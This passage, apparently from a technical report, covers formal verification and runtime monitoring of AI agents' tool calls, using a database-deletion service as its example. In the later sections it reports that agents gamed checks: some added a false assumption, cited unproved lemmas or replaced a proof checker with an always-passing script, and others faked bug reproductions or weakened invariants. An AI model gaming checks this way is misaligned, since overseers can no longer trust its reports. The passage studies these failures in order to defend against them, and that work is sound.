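| A report arrives just after the agent has looked and delays its next commands | The agent's look waits up to 1.2 seconds for a pending detection |
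| Input of the wrong kind reaches a program, such as a command typed as a passphrase | The sender holds it once and explains why |
| The harness interrupts a program that the agent has just answered | The observer first reports that the program is asking again |

The team checked the first five rules with TLC in a model of 499 states, using seven properties about the order of input, interruptions and reports. The protocol violates five of these properties without the rules and none with them. The other two hold either way, so this comparison doesn't show that they need the rules. In a second model, which covers the last two rules, 145 states violate the invariants when those rules are removed, and none of the 114 reachable states does when they are included. A separate state explorer written for the project gave the same results as TLC in every configuration.

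Yang and colleagues also checked that the protocol lets the agent answer a running program, lets the observer interrupt one, and allows a new command after a report. Without these checks, a service that refused everything could pass verification.

The model simplifies an important step by treating the observer's second check and the interruption as a single action, as the repaired deletion service does with its test and erasure. If a real program can exit between the check and the interruption, the model doesn't cover what happens next. The team therefore also ran 30 test cases with real processes and no language model. These reproduced four of the seven forbidden orders when the relevant rules were missing, and all four tests passed once the rules were in place.

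In 25 tasks blocked by a question, an agent completed 17 with its ordinary terminal and all 25 with Receipt. It completed 20 with a version that kept the same holding and interruption rules but replaced the full report with a one-line notice, so most of the gain came from the fuller information. Each figure comes from one run per task with one language model, so the difference between 17 and 20 could easily be chance. A company has since released the detector in its commercial agent software, where it records waiting programs without interrupting them, so the release doesn't use the whole checked protocol.

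### Interfaces that refuse

Receipt's enforced protocol is small enough to check completely, but it covers only one agent at one terminal. S-Bus, a server for shared text, is closer to a service with many callers, and TLC checked its design with three agents. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) describes another possible example of such a service, a draft standard for a gate that approves or denies each request based on the agent's earlier requests. TLC searched about 4.3 billion states with two agents and found no violation of 11 invariants.

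These checks cover the agents' history, not the state of the data, so they wouldn't establish that a snapshot is current. The gate also counts each agent separately. In one experiment, it approved two actions per agent, then escalated further ones and then denied them, so *N* agents obtained 2*N* approvals. A limit on the total would need a counter that all agents share.

Other projects prove properties of the gate or search a different kind of model. *LEANGUARD* (2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to show that its gate allows a call only when the written policy does. The rule is

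allow ⇔ (some permission applies) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no error occurs).

For Delete, a requirement might be that the snapshot is current. The proof makes no assumptions about the language model, so it covers any caller. It does assume that every consequential call passes through the gate and that the gate's observations match the real state. The second assumption is harder to satisfy with many agents, because another agent may write between the gate's check and the deletion. The service therefore still needs its own atomic Delete.

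*Proof-Carrying Contracts* deals with outdated information more directly. Its gate allows a call only if the contract would still hold afterwards in every state that the agent can't rule out. So it refuses a Delete if the agent can't rule out a recent write. This is safe only if the model of what Delete does is correct, and on a busy database the gate could refuse almost every deletion.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) examines data flow rather than the order of calls. It uses Alloy, a modelling language whose analyser searches all runs up to a chosen length, to check that private data can't reach an unauthorised tool. The results are preliminary.

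The public examples of model-checked interfaces for AI agents come from research groups and a single-author draft standard. None of them covers a cloud provider's operations for deleting, restoring or transferring customers' data. No cloud provider is known to have published a model-checked interface for agents, but one may have described it only in product documentation or kept the model private.

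## Does the running service obey the checked model?

TLC never reads the code that customers' data depend on. In the repaired specification, Delete tests its guard and erases the database in one step. A programmer might implement it like this:

```
if latest_snapshot(db) == current_version(db):
    erase(db)
```

Each line matches part of the specification, but another caller's write can take effect between them. This is the two-step design again, whereas the design that passed the team's check was the one-step design.

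The running code conforms to the checked model if it does only what the model allows. To check this precisely, an engineer maps the code's data to the model's variables. For the deletion service, `ver` might come from a version column, `snap` from the newest file in the snapshot store, and `gone` from whether the database still exists. Under this mapping, the code conforms if it starts in a state that maps to `Init` and each of its steps either maps to Write, Snapshot or Delete, or leaves all three variables unchanged. Steps such as opening a connection change none of them, so the code may take thousands of steps for each step of the model. If the code conforms, `Safe` holds in the real service too. The two-line program doesn't conform, because `gone` can become true while `snap` and `ver` differ.

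### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

Some teams avoid this problem by proving properties of the code itself. In *An empirical study on the correctness of formally verified distributed systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, three systems with verified implementations. Through code review and testing, they found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave clients wrong results.

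| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary with unverified parts | 11 | Chapar assumed that the network never loses packets |
| Specification | 2 | An incomplete or incorrect specification |
| Verification tools | 3 | A verifier wrongly reported that a program had passed |

The code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system was only a few hundred lines long in most cases. The bugs came from wrong assumptions about how those three behave. Verdi's server, for example, assumed that one network read always returns a whole request.

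Verdi also used spaces and newlines to separate commands from their arguments, but didn't escape these characters inside an argument. If the deletion service had the same bug, a request to delete a database named `orders old` could delete `orders`. Checking the TLA+ model can't reveal this bug, because the service in the model always reads calls correctly.

Another wrong assumption was that a disk operation either finishes or has no effect when a machine crashes. Suppose Snapshot records that it has copied version 8, but the machine crashes halfway through the copy. After the restart, Delete's guard compares 8 with 8 and allows the deletion, although half of the copy is missing.

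For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from unverified systems and found protocol bugs in every system. According to a summary on the blog The Morning Paper, the two groups shouldn't be compared too directly, because the unverified systems had far more users and had met far more unusual conditions. The verified systems might have shown more boundary bugs under the same use. The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is still good evidence for the proofs.

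The team then built PK, a set of testing tools that catches 13 of the 16 bugs. PK exposes the system to unusual network and file behaviour, uses timeouts to test liveness, and adds deliberate errors to the code to see whether verification detects them.

### Replaying a log

Engineers can also check a system's logs for differences between the code and the model. Amazon built PObserve for this in 2023. According to Brooker and Desai, it takes structured logs from tests or production and checks afterwards whether the P specification allows the recorded behaviour.

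The same technique in TLA+ is known as trace validation. Suppose the deletion service logs every call that takes effect, and the log of one database has three entries:

```
Log == << [op |-> "Snapshot", ver |-> 0],
          [op |-> "Write",    ver |-> 1],
          [op |-> "Delete"] >>

Replay ==
  /\ i <= Len(Log)
  /\ i' = i + 1
  /\ \/ Log[i].op = "Snapshot" /\ Snapshot /\ snap' = Log[i].ver
     \/ Log[i].op = "Write" /\ Write /\ ver' = Log[i].ver
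     \/ Log[i].op = "Delete" /\ Delete

Unfinished == i <= Len(Log)
```

The new variable `i` starts at 1 and gives the position of the next log entry. Replay replaces `Next` and allows an action only if the log has that action at position `i` and the version numbers agree.

| Log entry | `ver` before | `snap` before | Does the specification allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot of version 0 | 0 | none | Yes, and `snap` becomes 0 |
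| Write of version 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes, and `ver` becomes 1 |
| Delete | 1 | 0 | No, because the numbers differ |

TLC can't get past the third entry in the log. `Unfinished` is listed as an invariant in the hope that TLC will refute it, as with `NeverDeleted`, because a counterexample would be a run of the model that produces the whole log. TLC reports no error here, so no such run exists and the service has broken the specification. If the log had another Snapshot, of version 1, just before the Delete, TLC would reach the end.

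The log doesn't have to record the guard's result, because the replay computes it from the earlier entries. For a database with many writes, the engineer would let Write add 1 to the version without limit. The search stays finite because the log is finite.

The log should also include refused calls. Otherwise, a service that refuses every Delete would pass the check. A refused Delete fits the specification only if its guard was false at that point.

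Sorting log entries by time can put them in the wrong order if the clocks on different machines disagree by a few milliseconds. The log above might then read Write, Snapshot, Delete, which would be a safe order. The mistake is detectable from the version numbers, because a snapshot taken after the write would hold version 1 instead of 0.

Replaying a log checks only the runs that happened. The two-line program passes until a write falls between its lines, and by the time PObserve or TLC reports the violation, the database is gone. But production logs cover far more runs than tests do, and without the check, people might not notice the loss until they needed version 1.

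### Generating the code, or testing it against a proved version

A generator that turns each TLA+ action into code would replace the hand translation. It could turn Delete into a single database transaction, which would close the gap between the two lines if the database isolates transactions strictly enough. Many databases default to weaker isolation, which lets another transaction change the version number after Delete has read it. The generated code would then lose data just as the two-line program does. The generator may also have bugs, like those Fonseca and colleagues found in verification tools.

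Amazon used a different approach for Cedar, a language for writing access policies that it introduced in 2023. According to Brooker and Desai, the team wrote an implementation in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that this version satisfies various security properties. The production version is in Rust, and the team checks it with differential testing, which runs both versions on the same inputs and compares their answers.

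This works well for Cedar because each answer depends only on the policy and the data supplied with the request. In the deletion service, the answer also depends on earlier calls and on how the steps of different callers interleave, so a comparison has to control the order of events. Amazon does this with deterministic simulation, which runs a distributed system on a single thread while the test controls when each task runs and each message arrives. Engineers can specify an order they consider risky or have the simulator try many.

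TLC's counterexample to the two-step design can become a test that takes a snapshot, lets Delete pass its guard, stores a write, and then lets Delete continue. The two-line program fails this test every time. A program that passes could still be unsafe when the steps run in a different order.

### What a monitor can enforce

A runtime monitor checks each call before it takes effect, so it can prevent a loss that a log check would only report. The rule "no Delete unless a Snapshot has followed the last Write" needs a monitor with just two states. It starts in Stale:

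| Current state | Write | Snapshot | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | Stay in Stale | Go to Fresh | Block |
| Fresh | Go to Stale | Stay in Fresh | Allow |

This is a safety property, so any violation occurs within a finite number of calls. If a Delete goes through while the snapshot is stale, no later call can make the run acceptable. The monitor can therefore identify which call to block.

A monitor can't enforce a liveness property by blocking calls. Under the rule "an agent that reserves a database eventually releases it", a missing release may always come later, so the monitor never observes a violation that would justify blocking a call. Even if it could predict that the agent would never release the database, blocking other calls wouldn't make the agent release it.

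A deadline, such as "released within ten minutes", turns the rule into a safety property, because a violation is detectable once the ten minutes have passed. The service can then end the reservation itself, as it does when a lease expires.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo's *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) sets the end of the agent's session as the deadline for required actions. The monitor reminds the agent of anything it still has to do, and records a failure if the session ends before it is done. When a rule requires a particular call next, the monitor blocks every other call, but the agent can still leave the rule unmet by stopping.

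### Agent-C

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which checks a tool call while the language model is generating it. Developers write rules about order in a small language. A rule for the deletion service could be:

```
Before(delete(db = d), True,
       snapshot(db = e), d == e && state(current(d)) == true)
```

This rule requires a snapshot of the same database before every deletion. The `state` part calls a function, here named `current`, that queries the service to check whether the snapshot is up to date. Without that check, the order Snapshot, Write, Delete would satisfy the rule.

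Agent-C adds each proposed call to the record of earlier ones and translates everything into a logical formula. The solver Z3 then determines whether the run can still satisfy all the rules. If it can't, the language model has to try again. When Agent-C has access to the model's token probabilities, it can back up and regenerate only part of the text, but with commercial models it has to prompt again.

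The team tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, with 165 ordinary tasks and 34 in which the user tries to get something forbidden. In one of those 34, a customer insists on a refund to a PayPal account, although the policy allows only the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund even though its prompt contained the policy. With Agent-C, the model refused and passed the case to a person.

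With Agent-C, conformance with the policies rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules rose by about four percentage points for each model. The increase in completed tasks is more informative, because Kamath and colleagues prove that Agent-C never passes on a call that breaks its rules, so we would expect 100% conformance if the rules encode the policies correctly.

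The proof only partly covers liveness. Agent-C also has an After rule, such as "after opening a file, close it". If an agent stops before closing the file, Agent-C marks the run as ending in an error. The theorem about complete runs applies only to runs that end without an error.

### Symbolic temporal supervision

ContrAgent, a monitor by Xiao and colleagues, uses automata like the two-state example above. Each rule has an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee about the agent's calls. A failure report can therefore distinguish the agent's faults from external ones, such as an invalid authorisation from another system. The monitor can use the same rules to block calls as they happen or to evaluate a recorded log.

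In the main live test, an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash handled 280 customer-service tasks in seven areas, including banking and healthcare. The written procedure permitted the customer's goal in some tasks and forbade it in others.

| Method | Permitted goals completed | Forbidden goals blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
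| Second language model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The prompt and the judge made the agent safer mainly by blocking too much. With a weaker language model, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden goals, but ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

ContrAgent can only enforce the rules it has. When the team replayed 5,435 recorded runs that had ended in a forbidden action, ContrAgent detected about 75% of them. The team attributes almost all the misses to conditions that the rules didn't cover, not to mistakes in reading the log. Two of the three authors work for Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software was the starting point for ContrAgent.

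### Soteria

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) adds a plan that a verifier checks before the agent calls any tool. The language model writes the plan as a graph of states, with tool calls and conditions on the arrows between them. Dafny then checks that every call satisfies the tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy. If a check fails, the model gets the error and may revise the plan up to eight times.

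Soteria can check liveness in a way that a monitor can't, because the plan contains the future calls. One rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. Soteria rejects plans with loops, so every path ends, and the verifier can check that the read occurs before the end.

The agent may still depart from the plan, so a monitor also checks each call against the policy. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can consult the plan for another way to finish the task. A stricter mode allows only the calls in the plan, but would block even a harmless look-up of another reservation.

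Soteria had no violations in 207 tasks with any of four language models. It also completed more tasks within the rules than four alternatives, including an agent with no guardrail. With Claude Opus 4.6, it succeeded in 88% of airline tasks, compared with 56% for the best alternative, though it cost more than twice as much per task.

The monitor eliminated the violations. In a comparison on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4 mini, agents committed 13 violations with an unverified plan, 10 with a verified plan, 12 when the plan was divided into reusable parts, and none with the monitor. He and colleagues also corrected wrong rules and added missing ones while auditing the results, so the 100% applies to a rule set they had already improved using the same tasks.

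### When several agents share the data

Suppose agents A and B share a database, and each has its own copy of the two-state monitor. The database starts at version 7 with no snapshot.

| Step | Call | A's monitor | B's monitor | Version | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A takes a snapshot | Fresh | Stale | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | B writes | Fresh | Stale | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | A sends Delete | Allows it | Stale | None | 7 |

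Both monitors follow the rule correctly, yet version 8 is lost because A's monitor has no record of B's write.

None of the three systems guarantees safety in this case. Agent-C comes closest, since it can read the snapshot's real state just before the call and would block step 3. But Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes this state, so a write between the read and the deletion can still cause a loss. Xiao and colleagues treat other agents as part of the environment and leave the division of rules among several agents to future work. Soteria's policies apply to a single agent's calls. A plan could include a call that checks whether the snapshot is current, but the result may be out of date by the time the agent sends Delete.

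A single monitor for all agents would detect B's write, but it would need to check and erase in one atomic step, like the service's Delete. The separate monitors are still useful for rules about one agent's conduct, such as a rule that the agent must ask the customer before cancelling a booking.

### Proofs about one request

Google released a verifier for its Common Expression Language (CEL) in August 2026. Developers use CEL to write short conditions, such as rules for which programs may run on a cluster of servers. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) presents the verifier as a way to check agent-written policies, which may pass existing tests and still be wrong.

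In one example, a policy should allow ports 80 and 443 in production only. An agent shortens it to:

```
is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443
```

This version allows port 443 everywhere because "and" binds more tightly than "or". The verifier uses Z3 to compare the two versions and returns a counterexample with port 443 outside production. It can also check whether a condition holds for every input or whether a policy always refuses a certain kind of request.

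These checks cover all values of a port number, whereas TLC would need a finite range. But the verifier returns "Inconclusive" if the answer depends on a custom function it can't interpret, and it searches nested data only to a depth the user sets. Google claims that every violation the verifier reports is a real bug, but this doesn't rule out missed violations.

Amazon's proofs for Cedar cover the program that evaluates policies, while Google's verifier checks an individual policy. Both apply to a single decision. For the deletion service, a CEL policy could allow Delete only if the request's snapshot number equals its version number, and the verifier could prove that the policy enforces this rule for all numbers. The proof would not cover a write that arrives between the decision and the erasure.

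A proof about sequences, such as the inductive proof of `Safe`, must also include what each operation does to the data. An access policy contains only the condition for allowing a call, so the engineer has to add each operation's effect before a solver such as Z3 can check the steps of the proof.

### Every path to the data

All of these guarantees depend on complete mediation: every operation with a protected effect must pass through the check. The three monitors sit between an agent and its tools. In one of Soteria's examples, the airline's interface would carry out a cancellation even if the agent had skipped a required check, so a script that called the interface directly would bypass the monitor.

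Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, argue that designers should define protected operations by their effect instead of by the tool's name. If an agent must not send out private data, checking only the email tool is not enough, because the agent could also send the data through a web request, a browser or the command line.

Zheng and Yang, who founded a security company, tested a prototype that requires proof of authorisation at the point where an effect occurs. The prototype allowed no harmful effect in 2,560 simulated attacks. However, they assume that an attacker can't bypass every mandatory check, and they don't present the result as an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed.

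In the deletion service, the protected effect is the loss of the only current copy of some data. Deleting the storage volume or destroying the encryption key has this effect. The service's own operations can also cause a similar loss without a Delete. If an agent empties every table with a Write and then calls Snapshot, the empty version replaces the last useful copy, but `Safe` still holds because the database exists. To prevent this, the service would have to keep older snapshots for a while, and the specification would need an invariant that covers them.

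The operator can block paths that bypass the service by withholding the credentials they require. Only the service should be able to change the storage, and an agent's token should work only with the service. To check this, the operator can create a test database and try each path with the agent's token. Every attempt should be refused. The operator needs to repeat these tests whenever the storage provider adds an operation, because it may open another path to the data.

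## Who writes the specification, and who checks it?

Somebody has to write the rules before TLC, a solver or a monitor can check anything against them, and writing them has been slow. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *Specula* that their earlier TLA+ specifications of the coordination service ZooKeeper and the operating system Asterinas took months. The Cosmos DB specification took two person-months. Microsoft and Amazon can justify this effort because one error in a database may affect thousands of customers.

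The calculation is different for a company that exposes 300 small tools to agents and changes ten of them every week. If each change needs two days of specification work, the company needs four full-time engineers to do it. Each tool is simpler than a database, but fewer users benefit from the work.

Proofs about code take even more work. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), a summary of an essay by the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann, reports that the 8,700 lines of C in seL4, a verified operating system kernel, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is fewer than two lines of C per working day, and about 23 lines of proof for each line of C. The proofs for the verified compiler CompCert are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

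Language models could greatly reduce the effort this work takes, but their output is easy to overrate. A specification that parses can be read by the tools, and one that passes TLC satisfies its own properties within the chosen bounds, but either may still not describe what the author meant.

### Specifications from a description

Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues tested 30 language models on 26 published specifications in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026). The models had to write each specification from its natural-language comments, though some prompts also included part of the specification. The researchers used four prompt styles with each of the 25 open-weight models and one with each of the five commercial models. Each run allowed only one attempt, so the models could not correct errors that the parser reported.

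| Models | Prompt | Parsed | Passed TLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 open-weight models | Three examples | 26.6% | 0% |
| 25 open-weight models | Three examples and guidance on structure | 24.9% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5 | Three examples | 100% | 26.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Three examples | 92.3% | 11.5% |

The TLC figures partly measure the test setup. For three of the four prompt styles, including the one with only examples, at least 97% of the open-weight models' TLC failures came from infrastructure problems such as missing modules. The 0% is therefore almost no evidence about the specifications themselves. The commercial models also received the examples-only prompts, so their scores may be too low as well.

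Bisharat and colleagues also call a TLC pass "semantic correctness", which overstates the result. *TLA+-Bench* (2026) more carefully describes the verdict as exact for one configuration and its named properties, but not as proof of correctness in general.

Many of the parsing errors were trivial, such as semicolons from other programming languages. A model that can run the parser can fix these itself, as Hillel Wayne, a consultant who teaches TLA+, found with Claude 3.7 (*AI is a gamechanger for TLA+ users*, Computer Things, 2025).

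### Specifications from code

A model may also reproduce a specification it has seen. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+?* (May 2026) describes how researchers asked Claude to specify etcd's implementation of Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent. The result parsed and ran, but it was essentially the specification from the appendix of the original Raft paper, with little about etcd.

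The benchmark SysMoBench gives language models the source code of 11 systems and scores their specifications in four stages. The slides for *SysMoBench* describe an earlier round with four models from 2025, in which most failed to write even a valid specification of etcd's Raft. By May 2026, leading models scored close to 100% on syntax, but only about 46% on agreement with logs of the running code and 41% on the invariants.

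Two errors in Claude Sonnet's specification of ZooKeeper explain the gap. A ZooKeeper server keeps only the latest vote from each peer, but the specification also kept older ones, so it could reach states that never occur in the real system. When a message arrives from a newer election round, a real server advances its own round counter and accepts the message. The specification rejected the message, so it left out states that occur in every election. The second kind of error is more dangerous, because TLC can't find a violation in a state the model never reaches.

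*ALIAS* (2026) tests for recitation by renaming or hiding identifiers in its 111 tasks, so that a familiar name gives the model less help.

Specula, built by much of the same team, is a system that has coding agents compare their specification with the code repeatedly:

1. The agents infer invariants from the code, its documentation and past bug reports, and cite evidence for each one.
2. They write a TLA+ model that includes whatever those invariants depend on.
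3. They add logging to the code, run it, and check whether the model can reproduce the logs.
4. TLC searches the model for violations.
5. For each violation, the agents try to force the same sequence of events in the running code, for example by inserting delays.

With Claude Opus 4.8 as the default model, Specula found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems, 207 of them new. Cheng, Su and colleagues reported 89 to developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24 by July 2026. One confirmed bug was a deadlock that had been in libgomp, a library for parallel programs, for at least five years. The team claims no false positives, on the grounds that Specula reproduced the bugs in running code. Reproducing a bug shows that the behaviour is real, but the developers still have to agree that it is wrong.

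The same language model found far fewer bugs without Specula. On five of the systems, Claude alone found two bugs, Claude with the standard TLA+ tools found three, and Specula found 62. The choice of language model also mattered, since Specula found only ten of the 62 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with Haiku 4.5.

A check took a median of 3.7 hours and cost $57 in model fees. At that price, checking the ten weekly changes in the earlier example would cost about $570, so engineers' time might become the larger expense. For libgomp, people spent an hour and a half confirming two bugs.

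Specula had to repair its first model of all 48 systems and revise the invariants for 36. Of the violations that reached the fifth step, 47.5% were real bugs and 48.8% came from mistakes in the model or its invariants. An operator who gets a counterexample from an AI-written specification should therefore not assume that the service is at fault.

Some repairs also made the model worse. When a model couldn't reproduce a log, the agents tended to loosen it until it could, for instance by letting a server vote for any candidate. For the deletion service, a model with an unguarded Delete would reproduce every log of a correct service. Log replay only catches models that allow too little, so Specula also runs TLC on the repaired model. TLC would reject the unguarded Delete because it violates `Safe`, but it can catch a model that allows too much only if an invariant forbids the extra behavior.

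### Machine-checked proofs

Proofs seem safer to delegate than specifications. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense, because a small, verified proof checker will reject any invalid proof and make the model try again. The argument holds for the proof, but somebody still has to check that the theorem is the intended one.

*TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, November 2026) tested how well agents can prove properties with TLAPS, the proof system for TLA+. It used 70 properties from 12 specifications of protocols and real systems, and the agents had to find the inductive invariants themselves. A property counted as proved if at least one of three runs succeeded.

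| Model at maximum effort | Properties proved, out of 70 | Cost of all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31 | $329 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 | $1,086 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 15 | $5,602 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7 | $31 |

The best result, 44%, understates what the models can do with ordinary specifications, because the team had removed tasks that agents found too easy. Sol and Astra each proved all 15 properties of a protocol that keeps processor caches consistent, but no model proved the one property of Wildfire, a more complicated protocol of the same kind.

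Terra wrote about 13,000 lines on two properties of ZooKeeper's leader election but proved neither because it chose a poor invariant. Astra proved both by treating recorded votes and acknowledgements still in transit alike, as claims of support for a leader. It then needed only a short argument for each protocol step to show that the step preserves those claims.

Some agents tried to cheat the checker. One added an assumption equal to `FALSE`, from which any theorem follows. Another cited a lemma whose proof it had left out, and a third replaced the proof checker with a script that always reported success. Kleppmann's argument therefore holds only if the agent can't change the checker or add assumptions to the theorem. The benchmark keeps the specification and theorems read-only, requires a proof of every lemma used, and rechecks the result in a fresh environment.

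### Three ways to pass and still be wrong

The deletion service shows how such mistakes get past TLC. All three examples start from designs described earlier.

Suppose agents can also call Discard, which removes a snapshot to save storage. Like the earlier Expire action, it can destroy the only remaining copy after a deletion. If the language model leaves Discard out of the specification, TLC finds the usual seven states and no error. If the specification includes Discard but allows it only while the database exists, TLC also finds seven states. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the number of states whether the specification includes Discard.

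**An invariant that is true by construction.** The language model adds a variable, `backed`, that is false at the start and that only Delete changes:

```
Delete == /\ ~gone
          /\ snap = ver
          /\ gone' = TRUE
          /\ backed' = TRUE
          /\ UNCHANGED <<ver, snap>>

BackedUp == gone => backed
```

`BackedUp` looks like `Safe`, but it holds whatever the guard is, because Delete sets both variables at once. If someone removes the line `snap = ver`, TLC finds ten states and still reports no error, although three of those states have no copy of the last version.

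**A repair that weakens the property.** The two-step design loses version 1 through Snapshot, Check, Write, Remove. A language model that receives this counterexample might replace `Safe` with a weaker invariant:

```
HasSnapshot == gone => snap # none
```

All 11 states satisfy it, including the one in which version 1 is lost, because an old snapshot exists there.

The language model could instead keep `Safe` and add `~cleared` to the guard of Write. TLC then finds nine states and no error. This is the sound repair from the interlocking table if the service refuses writes during a deletion. Otherwise, the added condition only assumes that the race can't happen. Wayne saw Claude propose both kinds of bad repair, declaring a race acceptable or adding a constraint that races don't happen. He objects that a specification has to describe the mechanism that prevents the race.

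### Planting faults

To find out whether the invariant detects anything, an engineer can put known faults into a specification and expect TLC to find them. The repaired deletion service has five guard conditions, so the simplest test is to remove each one in turn and check `Safe`:

| Removed condition | TLC's result | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| `snap = ver` from Delete | Violation after one step | The service deletes a database with no snapshot |
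| `~gone` from Write | Violation after three steps | A write after the deletion has no snapshot |
| `~gone` from Snapshot | No error | The model is too simple |
| `~gone` from Delete | No error | A second deletion changes nothing here |
| `ver = 0` from Write | No error | The condition only limits the size of the model |

In the model's version of the third row, a Snapshot taken after the deletion records the last version number again, so nothing changes, but a real service might overwrite the good snapshot with an empty volume. The model can show this if Snapshot sets `snap` to `none` when the database is gone. Removing the guard then produces the counterexample Snapshot, Delete, Snapshot.

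This test also exposes `BackedUp`, which accepts a Delete without the version check. It doesn't expose `HasSnapshot`, because removing the version check altogether lets the service delete a database with no snapshot, which `HasSnapshot` forbids. Exposing `HasSnapshot` takes a subtler fault, such as a guard that accepts any snapshot, however old. Past faulty designs are useful here, and every future version of the invariant should reject the two-step Delete.

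A program can find a Discard action missing from the specification, which planted faults can't reveal, by comparing the service's list of calls with the specification's actions. Replaying a log will expose the omission too, because the replay will stop at the first Discard entry. The earlier check that a legitimate deletion is reachable also needs to be repeated after each repair.

### What people still have to read

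If tools check that the model matches the code and satisfies the properties, people can concentrate on the properties. `Safe` is one line, and an engineer can explain it to the person responsible for the data without teaching them TLA+. That person can also judge examples such as "snapshot, write, delete: refused".

The reviewer needs to see the assumptions and the bounds as well. While preparing TLAPS-Bench, the team found 46 problems in existing specifications. In a MongoDB specification, a transaction could use two routers that read the data as of different times, which broke the promised isolation. Model checking had missed this because the configuration it checked had only one router.

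Evidence from the code can't settle what a rule should be. About 87% of Specula's invariants cite the implementation or its comments as evidence, so an inferred rule may repeat the code's mistake. In one case, Specula found that MongoDB can be configured to report an entry as committed when most servers hold it only in memory, and it used a weaker invariant because the project's history showed that this was deliberate. In the deletion service, an agent might infer `HasSnapshot` from an old change that allowed outdated snapshots for speed, but a person would still have to decide whether that change was policy or an error.

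Reviewers can miss mistakes even in a short list of statements. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the company Succinct had people audit the definitions and statements on which its proofs depended. Mistakes in these had weakened some theorems, and the team found most of the problems only after building a tool to present the material to reviewers. Succinct nevertheless reports that the verification uncovered a real bug and took only one to two times as long as writing the paper it checked.

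### Practitioners' views

Wayne calls language models a force multiplier for specifications, even though most of his income comes from teaching skills that the models may replace. Claude correctly explained error traces of more than 20 steps and filled in the tedious `UNCHANGED` lines, but most of the properties it proposed were trivial or too close to the implementation. Wayne also cites Cheng Huang of Microsoft's Azure, who had written TLA+ specifications for a decade and judged that an AI-generated one rivalled human work. That specification had helped find a bug in production.

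Wayne tested a model from early 2025 with an expert supervising it. His follow-up a year later, *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, reports that 4% of the TLA+ specifications on GitHub contain the word "Claude", and that the results are not good when beginners rely on AI. The beginners' results are consistent with his earlier tests, since an expert notices when a repair removes a race condition only by assuming it cannot happen.

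Thoughtworks' *Technology Radar* (2026), a twice-yearly guide from a technology consultancy, sorts tools into Adopt, Trial, Assess and Caution. The November 2026 edition put TLA+ in Assess, which is for tools worth exploring to understand how they would affect a business. Thoughtworks says that coding agents have reduced the effort TLA+ takes and increased its value, but that teams must still review the specifications. Quint, a language with the same underlying logic and a more familiar syntax, is also in Assess, partly because it makes agents' specifications easier to review.

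### When agents write their own rules

A company may want the agents that call a service to help write the service's guards. None of these studies shows a language model weakening a rule to gain more freedom later. In TraceFix, for example, one model wrote the protocol and different models worked under it. In TLAPS-Bench and Specula, models cheated to pass a check, sometimes against explicit instructions. When Specula ran with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 39 false bugs reached the reproduction step, and in six cases the agent faked a reproduction by putting the running system into an illegal state.

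An operator can guard against this without knowing the motive, because a weakened rule permits the same unsafe calls either way. Agents can propose changes to the specification, but they should not be able to approve them or alter the properties, the bounds or the checker. This separation also has to cover agents that act for the same user or share credentials. Otherwise, one could approve another's change.

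A tool can flag many weakened properties automatically. Before accepting a new invariant, it can check whether every state that satisfies the new invariant also satisfies the old one. `HasSnapshot` fails this check in a state where the database is gone, its last version was 1 and the snapshot holds version 0. The tool can then show that state to the person who must approve the change.
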